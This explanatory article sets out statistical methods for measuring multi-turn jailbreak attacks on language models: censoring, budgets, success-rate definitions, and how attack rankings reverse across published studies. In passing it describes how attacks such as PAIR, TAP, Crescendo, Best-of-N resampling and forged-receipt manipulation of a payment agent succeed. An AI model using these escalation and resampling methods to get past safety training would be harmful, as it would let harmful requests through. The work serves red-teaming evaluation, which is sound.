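# Statistics for multi-turn red teaming when attacks stop at the first success

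## What is a multi-turn red-teaming run?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone with worse intentions does. For a large language model, the attacker tries to draw out responses that the developer has trained the model to withhold. Early tests mostly sent a single harmful request and recorded whether the model complied. In multi-turn red teaming, the attacker, who may be a person or another language model, holds a conversation with the model and adapts the next message to each reply. The extra turns can matter a good deal. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced human red teamers attacked four defended models, and about 92% of the successful conversations on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, took more than one turn.

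The main result is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked. The conversations behind this rate differ in length. Most testers end a conversation as soon as the attack works, and other conversations end for different reasons. What we can learn from the rate depends on why the conversations ended.

### From first message to verdict

A password game can illustrate the parts of a run without any harmful content. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a public game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. Players' recorded attacks numbered 279,000. The run below is an invented example of the same type.

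Suppose the model under test, or target model, has a code word and instructions to keep it secret. The attacker's goal is to get the target model to reveal the word. In a real test, a goal is one harmful request that the attacker tries to get the target model to fulfil. The attacker may send at most ten messages, a limit called the budget. The first message asks for the word outright, and the target model declines. That message and its reply make up one turn. The second message changes the subject, and the target model replies without revealing the word. The third reply contains the word. After each reply, a judge (here a line of code that searches the text for the word) returns a verdict, which is "no" for the first two replies and "yes" for the third. The "yes" ends the run after three turns, with seven unused, so the first-success time, written T, is 3.

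Turn 3 differs from a third independent try because the target model replies with the earlier turns in view. In *MT-JailBench*, a test bench for multi-turn attacks, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the reply at turn t as rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁), where M is the target model, qₜ is the attacker's message and Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before that turn. A new attempt has the same goal but starts with an empty history for the target model, though the attacker may still use what it learned earlier. In *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave their attacking agent five turns per run and, if it judged that it had failed, one more attempt that drew on what it had learned from the first.

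Judging a real attack is harder than searching for a word. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an automated attack service that used an application's diagnostic feedback to refine its request but never obtained the credential it sought. In another episode, the application rejected the opening request but later accepted a claimed authorization, and confidential values ended up where they should not have been. A judge therefore can't determine the outcome from an early refusal or a helpful tone. Many testers use language models as judges. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three of them score every reply from 1 to 5 and declared success when at least two gave a 4 or more. Other tests define success differently, so their success rates measure different things.

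Budgets vary just as much. Li and colleagues gave each person 30 minutes per attempt. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to ten attack plans per goal and up to ten turns per plan, and counted T in plans. In Zhang and colleagues' test bench, an attacker can respond to a reply by moving on, retrying the same turn, restarting or giving up. A retry adds a target call (one more response from the model under test) without lengthening the conversation. A five-turn conversation may therefore have used twenty target calls, so a value of T is hard to interpret without its unit.

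### Three kinds of stopping

The word "stopping" covers three events in this field, and they have different statistical consequences.

A run stops at success, mostly to save turns. Some testers let conversations continue to a fixed length anyway, as in *PsychJail* (2026). Against one target model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, its attack had worked on 64% of goals after one turn and on 80% after two, so most of the later turns in its five-turn conversations came after the success. Those turns cannot change T, but they can distort other figures, because an average over the whole conversation mixes the persuasion that worked with whatever followed it.

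A run also stops without success, because it reaches its limit or because the attacker gives up. Owiredu-Ashley's protocol provided for both. A run ended after ten rounds, or earlier if the attacking model refused twice in succession to write an attack. (Attacking models often have safety training too, and it gets in the way.)

Finally, the tester stops the campaign, which is the whole collection of runs on all goals. The reason may be unrelated to the results, such as running out of money. Li and colleagues, for example, ended a separate test on biosecurity questions after 240 total hours of work. But a tester may also watch the results and stop once the success rate looks alarming or reassuring enough. The amount of evidence depends on the results only in this last case.

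Talokar and colleagues use "early stopping" to mean moving on from a goal after a success, while in clinical research the term usually means ending an entire trial based on interim results. Readers who see it in a red-teaming paper have to check which of the two the tester did.

### What a log reveals about T

The log below is invented. All six runs pursue different goals against the same target model, and for now the judge makes no mistakes.

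| Goal | Turns used | Limit | Outcome | Knowledge of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | success | T = 1 |
| B | 4 | 10 | success | T = 4 |
| C | 10 | 10 | no success, limit reached | T > 10 |
| D | 5 | 5 | no success, limit reached | T > 5 |
| E | 3 | 10 | no success, attacker gave up | T > 3 |
| F | 10 | 10 | success | T = 10 |

We know T exactly for goals A, B and F, but we have only a lower bound for C, D and E, which statisticians call censored observations. The idea comes from medicine. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists the usual causes: the study closes before the patient has relapsed, the patient drops out of contact, or some other event makes further observation impossible. Just as a patient might relapse after the record ends, the attack on goal C might have worked at turn 11, at turn 400, or never. The row shows only that the model resisted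 for ten turns.

C and F have the same number of turns and the same limit, and differ only in the outcome column. Another column should record why a failed run ended. Pfister and colleagues model an attacker's session as a pair, the number of messages and whether the defence blocked them all. That is enough to recover T or its lower bound, but not to tell why an unsuccessful attacker stopped.

That reason matters because the standard methods for censored data assume that the ending carries no information about what would have come next. Clark and colleagues write that patients who drop out at some point should be as likely to relapse later as those who stay. If the tester gave goal D five turns because of a coin toss before the run, D fairly represents other goals still unmet after five turns. But if the tester cut D short because the target model was refusing so firmly, the truncated runs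 are the ones least likely to succeed, and an analysis that treats them as typical will overstate how often attacks succeed later on. Goal E, which the attacker cut short, may have the same problem. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) avoid it by design in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They define T as the number of responses a model must generate to one prompt before an unsafe one appears, set a limit C, and observe the smaller of T and C. The limit may depend on the prompt, but never on the responses already seen.

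Let ASR@k be the share of goals on which the attack succeeds within k turns. From the log, ASR@3 is exactly 1 in 6, since every run either succeeded by turn 3 or lasted at least that long. ASR@5 could be 2 in 6 or 3 in 6, depending on whether the attack on goal E would have succeeded by turn 5. ASR@10 could be anywhere from 3 in 6 to 5 in 6, because the outcomes by turn 10 are unknown for both D and E.

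### Why equal limits help

If the tester gives every goal the same limit of k turns and no attacker quits early, stopping at the first success gives exactly the same ASR@k as letting every conversation run to turn k. ASR@k is the number of goals whose first success came by turn k, divided by the total number of goals. A run that succeeded by turn k counts as a success whatever would have happened in later turns, and a run that reached turn k without success counts as a failure. The same holds for every smaller number of turns.

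Much of the published work uses the same limit for every conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) looks for a model's first wrong answer within eight turns, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) looks for the first unsafe reply within ten. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) allows its agents twenty steps. All three treat conversations that reach the limit without a failure as censored. Because this censoring happens only at the common limit, the failure rate up to that point is simply the number of failed conversations divided by the total.

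In Owiredu-Ashley's small pilot of 15 runs (five goals against each of three models), three runs succeeded in round 1 and one in round 2. The reported average of 7.67 rounds per run implies that the other eleven all went the full ten, since (3 × 1 + 2 + 11 × 10) / 15 = 7.67. The success rate within ten rounds is therefore 4 in 15, or 27%, with no guesswork about unfinished runs. However, in three rounds against Gemini 3.1 Pro, two in one conversation and one in another, the attacking model refused to attack and the target received nothing. Those two conversations therefore had only eight and nine turns, despite running for ten rounds, and part of Gemini's apparent resistance was due to the attacker's refusals.

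The guarantee covers little beyond ASR@k. If runs have different turn limits, open cases like those in the invented log return. Other summaries, such as the average turn of success or the number of successes per turn, depend on when runs ended and can mislead even when all runs have the same limit. Judging errors also lose information, because a false "yes" at turn 2 ends the run and nobody will learn whether a real success would have come at turn 6. Chen and colleagues had the attacking agent decide whether it needed a second attempt, while a separate judge, GPT-4, scored the results, so a goal got no second attempt if the agent wrongly classified the first as a success.

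### A complete count is still an estimate

Even with equal limits and a perfect judge, the tester has observed ASR@k only for the goals in the test, and usually wants to know about a wider set of goals. Statisticians call the exact quantity of interest the estimand. Training material from ICH, the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, distinguishes it from the method of calculation and from the resulting number, the estimate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an estimand for red teaming needs a definition of success, a distribution of goals and a statement of the conditions under which the attacker works. One example is the probability that a given attacker, with ten turns, gets the target model to fulfil a goal drawn at random from a large population of fraud requests.

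The uncertainty of a result depends on the population it describes. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has wider error margins because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

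In an invented test, attacks succeed on 27 of 100 randomly drawn goals within ten turns. Another draw of 100 might have given 24 or 31. This variation between draws is sampling error, and a confidence interval puts a range on it. The textbook formula for a 95% interval gives 0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 100), or roughly 18% to 36%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if one computes such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average will contain the true value. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval does. For Owiredu-Ashley's 4 successes in 15 runs, Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives about 11% to 52%. Even that range is too narrow, because the formula treats the same five goals against three models as 15 independent draws. These intervals also don't account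 for a lenient judge, and a larger test with the same judge would give a narrower range around a success rate that is still too high.

Testers often need to make a decision rather than estimate a range. Suppose a developer will delay a release if ASR@10 exceeds 20%. The tester tests the hypothesis that the true rate is at most 20%, and rejecting it when it is true is a type I error, or false alarm. If the true rate is exactly 20%, 100 goals will produce 28 or more successes about 3.4% of the time. A tester who decides in advance to test 100 goals and raise an alarm at 28 or more successes therefore has at most about a 3.4% risk of a false alarm.

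A count of 27 successes is one too few to trigger the alarm. The campaign would have ended with 28, but with 27 the tester may be tempted to run another twenty goals to be sure. Checking again after those goals creates a second opportunity for a false alarm, so the 3.4% no longer applies. The usual calculations assume that intermediate results did not influence the analysis, which Greenland and colleagues list among the assumptions that people forget. Ending each conversation at its first success does not violate this assumption, but ending or extending the campaign because of the running count does. Testers who want to do that can use anytime-valid methods, whose error guarantees hold whenever data collection stops.

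## What does "attack success at k turns" measure?

The ASR@k figures from the invented log were simple counts, but the estimand behind them is a probability:

ASR@k = P(T ≤ k)

If the attack never works, T is infinite. T is random both because the tester draws the goal from some population and because a conversation about the same goal can go differently each time, since the attacker's and target model's outputs are usually partly random. If p(k) is the probability that a run on one particular goal succeeds within k turns, ASR@k is the average of p(k) over the population of goals. A test with one run per goal can estimate this average but can't show how p(k) varies between goals, because each goal yields only a success or a failure.

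The probability is also specific to one attacker, one judge and one configuration of the target model, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

The same quantity can be built up turn by turn. The hazard at turn t, written hₜ, is the probability of success at that turn if no earlier turn succeeded. An attack fails for k turns only if it fails at each of them, so

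ASR@k = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

The product on the right is the survival curve, the probability of no success through turn k. It never rises as k grows, so ASR@k never falls.

### What k counts

Papers use k to count different things. In *PsychJail* it counts turns in one conversation. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) it counts whole multi-turn attempts, so "ASR@5" means that at least one of five separate conversations succeeded. *MJ* (2026) distinguishes the two by writing ASRₖ@1 for one attempt of k turns and ASR₅@K for K attempts of five turns each.

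If attempts on a given goal are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.01, where 90 attempts raise the probability of success from 1% to about 60% although the attack is no better. No such formula holds for turns in general, because the hazard can rise or fall as the conversation goes on.

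A two-part budget allows s attempts of t turns each. The product s × t is a poor guide to the chance of success, as two invented goals illustrate. On the "slow" goal, the attack can't succeed before turn 4, and each turn from then on has a 10% chance of success. On the "now or never" goal, the first turn has a 10% chance and later turns have none, because the target model keeps refusing once it has refused. In both cases, the attacker has twelve turns in total and learns nothing between attempts.

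| Budget | Slow goal | Now-or-never goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt of 12 turns | 61% | 10% |
| 3 attempts of 4 turns | 27% | 27% |
| 12 attempts of 1 turn | 0% | 72% |

If attempts are independent, the success rate under a two-part budget of s attempts, each up to t turns long, is the average over goals of 1 − (1 − p(t))ˢ, where p(t) is again each goal's probability of success within t turns. If the attacker carries lessons from one attempt to the next, the attempts are not independent, and the success rate can only be measured by testing the whole sequence. Talokar and colleagues count T in plans, so a success on the third of their ten-turn plans may have taken up to thirty turns.

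Target calls are another separate unit. Some attacks delete a turn that went badly and replace it, so the finished conversation has fewer turns than the attack tried. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.7 turns for one such attack, CoA, and warns that this figure covers only the turns left at the end. Nguyen and colleagues tested another attack that produces up to 25 candidate answers per goal. It also calls the target model to rewrite requests and check for refusals, and the cap on candidate answers doesn't count those calls.

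Attacks that make the same number of calls can use very different amounts of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks against the base version of Tulu 3, an open model without safety training. All three succeeded on every goal within ten steps, but they needed different amounts of computation to succeed on half the goals. A template-based attack needed an average of 9.2 trillion arithmetic operations per goal, an attack using a second language model needed 11.2 trillion, and a gradient-based search needed 59.3 trillion. These averages exclude any computation after a success, so they measure how much an attacker uses per goual on average under a given step limit, not the probability of success when every goal has a fixed allowance of computation.

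The best unit depends on the question. Turns suit a question about long conversations, attempts suit one about users who start over, and computation matters most for an attacker who runs their own hardware. The tester has to choose the unit before the test and record the others as well, because nobody can recover them from a success rate.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates is meaningful when it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two estimands be relevant to the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate measure its estimand. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on the old one, a mismatch that no sample size could correct.

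Their main case is a very similar comparison from published red-teaming work. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, and 0.31 for GCG, a gradient-based attack. Their attack drew 8 responses under each of 49 sampling configurations, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG got a single response per goal. If a goal has a 1% chance of success per response, 392 independent responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. The 0.89 is therefore an estimate of how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is an estimate of how often a single response does.

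However, GCG had already run 500 optimisation steps on each goal, so it was not the low-effort attack. Each step produced a candidate string to append to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging responses to 392 of those 500 candidates. That would match the number of responses, but matching the computation would require a different test.

A comparison can be invalid even when the budgets match. The goals in a test are meant to represent a population of harmful requests, and some do so poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A high success rate on such prompts partly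 reflects a model answering harmless questions. The judge can also distort a comparison if it makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

Talokar and colleagues applied the coherence condition to their own results. X-Teaming, an older attack framework, defines a successful attack differently than they do, so they compared scores from a common grading procedure instead of success rates.

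### Asking again as a baseline

If extra responses alone raise the success rate, an attack should have to beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with the same 160 prompts. They sent each prompt unchanged 50 times at an unusually high temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study of 17 attacks on this model, with a similar number of tries, the best attack had a reported success rate of 88% and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, and the flaws in the prompt set mean that 83% overstates the harm. But the attacks were tested on the same easy prompts, so the small margin over repetition is still weak evidence that they work better.

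Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They took 50 requests from a different collection and drew 100 responses to each, again from Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judging methods. With 100 responses, it was 100% under a check that looks only for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Some of the responses without refusal phrases were incoherent, and an informal reading by hand put the rate at about 42%. An attack that needs 100 target calls to reach 42% on these requests therefore does no better than repeating each request 100 times.

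Another experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues helps explain why repetition works so well. They drew 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling configurations. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. At low temperatures, many prompts had almost no chance of success. At higher temperatures, the chance fell for many prompts but rose slightly above zero for others, and even a slight chance can produce a success in 49 tries. Two configurations can therefore have the same ASR@1 but very different success rates at a larger budget.

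### Two systems that change places

An invented example shows how far this can go. The goals, attacker, judge and unit are the same for both systems, so the comparison is coherent, and the judge makes no mistakes. System A has a hazard of 0.05 at every turn on every goal. System B has a hazard of 0.30 on 20% of goals (the soft ones) and 0.005 on the rest. The formulas are

- System A: ASR@k = 1 − 0.95ᵏ
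- System B: ASR@k = 0.2 × (1 − 0.70ᵏ) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.995ᵏ)

| | ASR@1 | ASR@3 | ASR@5 | ASR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 64.2% |
| System B | 6.4% | 14.3% | 18.6% | 27.6% |

System B looks worse after one turn, the two systems are level after three, and after twenty the attack has succeeded on more than twice as many goals against System A as against System B. On System B, the attack quickly succeeds on the easy goals and rarely succeeds on the rest. The average hazard over unmet goals therefore falls from 6.4% at turn 1 to 1.7% at turn 6, although the hazard on each goal never changes. A tester who saw only the falling average might conclude that System B becomes more careful as conversations lengthen. Using 6.4% in the formula for independent attempts would predict an ASR@20 of 73% for System B, but the true value is 27.6%.

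The mix of goals matters just as much. System A's figures would be the same for any mix, but System B would be the weaker system at twenty turns as well if soft goals made up more than about 60% of the population. The definition of ASR@k therefore has to include a distribution of goals. Which system is safer here depends on how long the attacker persists and what the attacker wants.

Summarizing the whole curve in one number still requires choosing a limit. Talokar and colleagues add up the success rates at every budget from 1 to the limit, so with a limit of ten plans, a goal met on the first plan contributes 10 and a goal met on the tenth contributes 1. Applied to turns in the invented example, the sum over three turns is 0.29 for System A and 0.32 for System B, while over twenty turns it is 7.8 for A and 4.3 for B. Because the ranking depends on the limit, publishing the curve itself is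 safer. Nguyen and colleagues also found in actual tests that changing the budget reversed the ranking of two attacks.

### Which reply has to be harmful?

So far a run has counted as a success if any reply within k turns was harmful. In their main results, Feng and colleagues argue instead for judging only the final reply. The two rules give the same answer when the judge that scores the final reply also ends each run at the first reply it judges harmful. They can differ when the attacker or another judge decides when to stop, or when every conversation runs to a fixed length.

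Counting only the final reply can give a very different success rate from counting any reply. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GOAT, an attack that has no way to check for success, always ran for ten turns. Averaged over five target models on HarmBench, it succeeded on 17.6% of goals when only the final reply counted and 63.0% when any reply counted. The choice can also change which attack scores higher. Against Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues' own attack, which is trained to stop when it has succeeded, scored 77.4% on the final reply, compared with 73.0% for an earlier attack with a fixed seven-turn plan. When any reply counted, the earlier attack scored higher, at 92.5% to 88.1%.

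Feng and colleagues object that counting a success in any reply gives one conversation several chances, so a ten-turn attack should be compared with a single-turn attack given ten attempts. If the ten-turn attack does worse, it is the weaker attack. They add that an attacker who continues after succeeding did not know it had succeeded, so its result is partly luck. Their point about equal chances is sound, and the resampling experiments support it. It justifies stating k and including a repetition baseline, but not ignoring the first nine replies. They concede that a later refusal can't take back a reply the model has already given, and they report the any-reply rate separately.

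Each rule fits a different attacker. The any-reply rate fits a person who reads every reply and can recognise a useful one. It also shows developers whether the model ever released harmful material. The final-reply rate fits an automated system that passes on its last result without checking the others. It measures the attacker's ability to stop as well as the model's resistance, and unlike P(T ≤ k), it can fall when the turn limit rises. The any-reply rule is natural for a test that stops at the first success.

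Neither rule is enough when the harm is spread over several replies. Zhang and colleagues allow for a judge that reads the whole conversation instead of the latest reply. Talokar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target model completes every phase of a plan, even if no single reply looks alarming. T is then the first turn at which the whole conversation meets the criterion.

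Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, have a third attacker in mind, one who faces monitoring. Every further target call gives the deployed system another opportunity to detect the attack, so they give late successes less credit. A failed goal scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − c × (K / N)²

Here K is the number of target calls after the first, N is the largest number allowed, and c sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng use c = 0.2, so a success counts for between 0.8 and 1. The penalty lowered the score of an attack called PAIR from 60% to 48% on one model, from 31% to 24.8% on another, and from 17% to 13.6% on a third. Each new score is exactly 0.8 times the original because PAIR used its full allowance of 20 iterations every time, so every success received the maximum penalty. The new score therefore added no information about timing.

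The score is also hard to interpret because it is not the probability of any event. The value of c is not based on a real detection rate, and the penalty depends on the tester's limit, N. For example, a success with K = 9 scores 0.84 if N is 10 and 0.998 if N is 100. A more direct approach is to assume that monitoring cuts the attacker off with probability d before each message after the first. The probability of succeeding before the cut-off is then the sum of P(T = t) × (1 − d)ᵗ⁻¹ over all turns t. For the invented systems with no turn limit, d = 0.2 gives 20.8% for System A and 15.6% for System B. With d = 0.5, System A gets 9.5% and System B gets 10.0%. System B is again the weaker system because an attacker who is likely to be cut off that soon depends almost entirely on the first few turns.

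## How much do results depend on the attack budget?

The ranking of the invented Systems A and B reversed as the turn limit grew. Rankings of real attacks and models also reverse, and a different budget can change a success rate by tens of percentage points.

### Rankings at 5 calls and at 100

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, allowing each up to 100 target calls per goal and stopping at the first success. Every response from the target model counted as a call, including refusals and responses used to warm up an attack. On 200 HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of goals after 5 calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP uses a second language model to refine its requests based on the target's replies, which helps early on. Best-of-N sends random variations of the original request and needed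 more calls to catch up.

TAP's early lead amounted to 34 goals and Best-of-N's final lead to only 9, so the second is less certain. But the two attacks also changed places in He and colleagues' averages over five target models on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests:

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
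| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

PAIR, which also refines requests with a second model, ranked last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. ReNeLLM, which rewrites each request and embeds it in a new scenario, ranked first throughout, so not every ranking depends on the budget. Rankings also depend on the target model. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, TAP still led Best-of-N after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%.

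Some attacks can't use a large budget. CodeAttack has only eight fixed templates, and He and colleagues sent them at temperature 0, so any calls after the eighth would have repeated earlier ones. With those eight calls, its average success rate on HarmBench was 90.7%, higher than any of the automated attacks except ReNeLLM achieved with 100 calls.

It isn't safe to assume that a moderate number of samples is enough for an audit. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) suggested that it often is, after finding that most of the increase from repeated sampling came between small and moderate numbers of samples. But in He and colleagues' averages, Best-of-N gained another 19 points between 30 and 100 calls. Against three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), their own attack's average success rate rose from 19.0% of goals with one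 call to 70.3% with twenty.

A large budget can also hide differences between target models. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, tested an attack that learns from its earlier attempts, with up to 100 attempts on each of 50 goals. After ten attempts it had succeeded on every goal against Qwen3 8B but only 40% against gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model. After 100 attempts the rates were 100% and 90%, so a gap of 60 points had shrunk to 10. (The paper labels these rates "ASR@4", but the 4 is a minimum harm score, not a budget.)

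### Five turns can mean ten calls or fifty

Each call in He and colleagues' test starts a new conversation, so their curves describe attempts, not turns. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attack methods on 159 HarmBench goals under two budgets. The "abundant" setting followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model per goal. The "limited" setting allowed three retries per turn, no restarts and ten exchanges in all. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, from the abundant setting to the limited one.

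| Target model | Crescendo | FITD | CoA | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +5.0 | −7.5 | −12.0 | −16.2 | −34.0 |
| GPT-5 | +0.8 | −5.7 | −35.2 | −24.8 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.6 | 0.0 | −13.2 | −20.8 | −35.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.2 | −4.4 | −20.8 | −31.3 | −27.0 |

Conversations could last at most five turns in both settings, so a tester could have labelled either set of results "ASR@5", although the rates differ by up to 36 points. Success rates fell most for the attacks that rely on retrying after a failure. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming start again with a new plan, and CoA backtracks. Crescendo follows a single strategy, and its rates hardly changed. It gained 5.0 points, or eight goals, on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, which may be due to chance or to the attacker moving on sooner from a turn that was going badly.

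These figures use each attack's own judge. Zhang and colleagues also counted only the successes that three judges all accepted, which makes the attacks easier to compare. On that count, X-Teaming was the strongest attack on all four target models with the abundant budget, while Crescendo was the strongest on three of the four with the limited budget. The two settings differ in several ways, including how many plans an attack may prepare, so we can't tell from these results which restriction mattered most.

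The same attack can also have different budgets in different papers. *TRACE* (2026) describes X-Teaming as three attempts of up to seven turns each, all of which run even if the first succeeds. In their abundant setting, Zhang and colleagues gave it ten plans of up to five turns each, tried one after another.

Extra turns help too, but how much depends on how the attacker uses them. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran X-Teaming for five turns on 159 HarmBench goals and gave the unsuccessful runs five more. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% when the attacker continued the same conversation. It rose to 33.9% when the attacker started a new conversation, replayed only the messages needed to reach its most promising turn, and continued from there. Across six target models, the average gains were 8.8 percentage points for the first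 method and 17.4 for the second. Both methods added the same number of turns, but the second used more target calls because it had to find the shorter history.

### Would asking again work as well?

Automated multi-turn attacks might also do no better than a single-turn attack repeated the same number of times. Recent results fit this for some attacks and contradict it for others.

In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), the closest match, one language model learned by trial and error to manipulate another that could use tools. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's success rate during training peaked at 73.1% with a single turn and 77.4% with up to three. The single-turn version could write longer messages but settled on short ones of about 70 tokens (word fragments). This was one comparison in one environment, and peak rates during training are a noisy measure.

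*APort Vault* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on a payment agent, counting transfers that the agent should not have made. Attacks using forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn trials. Repeating the single-turn attack would be a poor substitute here, because an attacker would need about 115 independent tries to match the 5.1% success rate of one multi-turn attack, though an estimate based on one success is very uncertain. The difference was small in the other categories. For example, attacks that claimed false authority succeeded 5 times in 18,885 single-turn trials and 13 times in 17,666 multi-turn trials. An average over all categories would have suggested that multi-turn attacks are better in general, but nearly all of the advantage came from forged receipts.

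Feng and colleagues call for giving single-turn attacks as many chances as multi-turn attacks, but many comparisons don't do this. *MultiBreak* (2026) found higher success rates for multi-turn conversations than for single-turn prompts with the same harmful aims, but it allowed one attempt at each, so a six-turn conversation got six responses and a single prompt got one. *Not All Turns Matter* has a better design. It limits multi-turn attacks to five turns and adjusts the single-turn attacks to make roughly the same number of calls to the target model.

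Wei and colleagues tested more directly what the earlier turns contribute. They removed messages from the beginning of successful conversations and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. For 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, the shortest ending that reached the same score was on average 51% of the original length. In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. Much of a conversation therefore seems to be a search for the right message, which repeated single-turn attempts could also do. But the attacker may have needed the earlier replies to find that message, and on average several of the later messages still had to be sent in the same conversation.

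Repeated runs can also replace elaborate planning in multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo's message writer, which reused one strategy with random variation, with X-Teaming's, which followed a different prepared plan on each run. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more slowly. Crescendo's was clearly ahead after three runs, but the two were about level after 15.

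### Fifteen closed models in two kinds of test

The choice between single-turn and multi-turn testing can also change which models look safest. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
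| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn attack success rate of the 15 models but the lowest multi-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was much lower than Nova 2 Lite's in the single-turn test and much higher in the multi-turn test. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by about half, so leaving out a model's settings can mislead readers as badly as leaving out the attack budget.

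The single-turn and multi-turn tests in the table must differ in more than the number of turns, such as in the wording of the attacks or the mix of goals. The success rates for all three Nova models were between 26 and 35 points lower in the multi-turn test, far more than chance could explain. If that test had opened with the same prompts as the single-turn test and then continued, no model's true success rate could have fallen, because ASR@k never falls as k grows. Conley and Chang's results are good evidence that a single-turn score can't substitute for a multi-turn one, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to the budget.

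Another difficulty is that Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeeded rather than the share of conversations with a success, and they count about 4.8 attacks per conversation on average. The 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore mean that attacks succeeded in about 11% of conversations, if every attack in those conversations succeeded, or in as many as 54%, if each success occurred in a different conversation. Neither figure is an ASR@k with a known k. The report's margins of error are also probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if attacks in the same conversation were independent.

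Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion that no tested model is free of risk. Its researchers chose prompts partly for their high success rates and tested the models without the extra filters a finished product might have. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The large differences between models are harder to attribute to Cisco's interests, since all 15 went through the same tests.

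### Counting calls or computation

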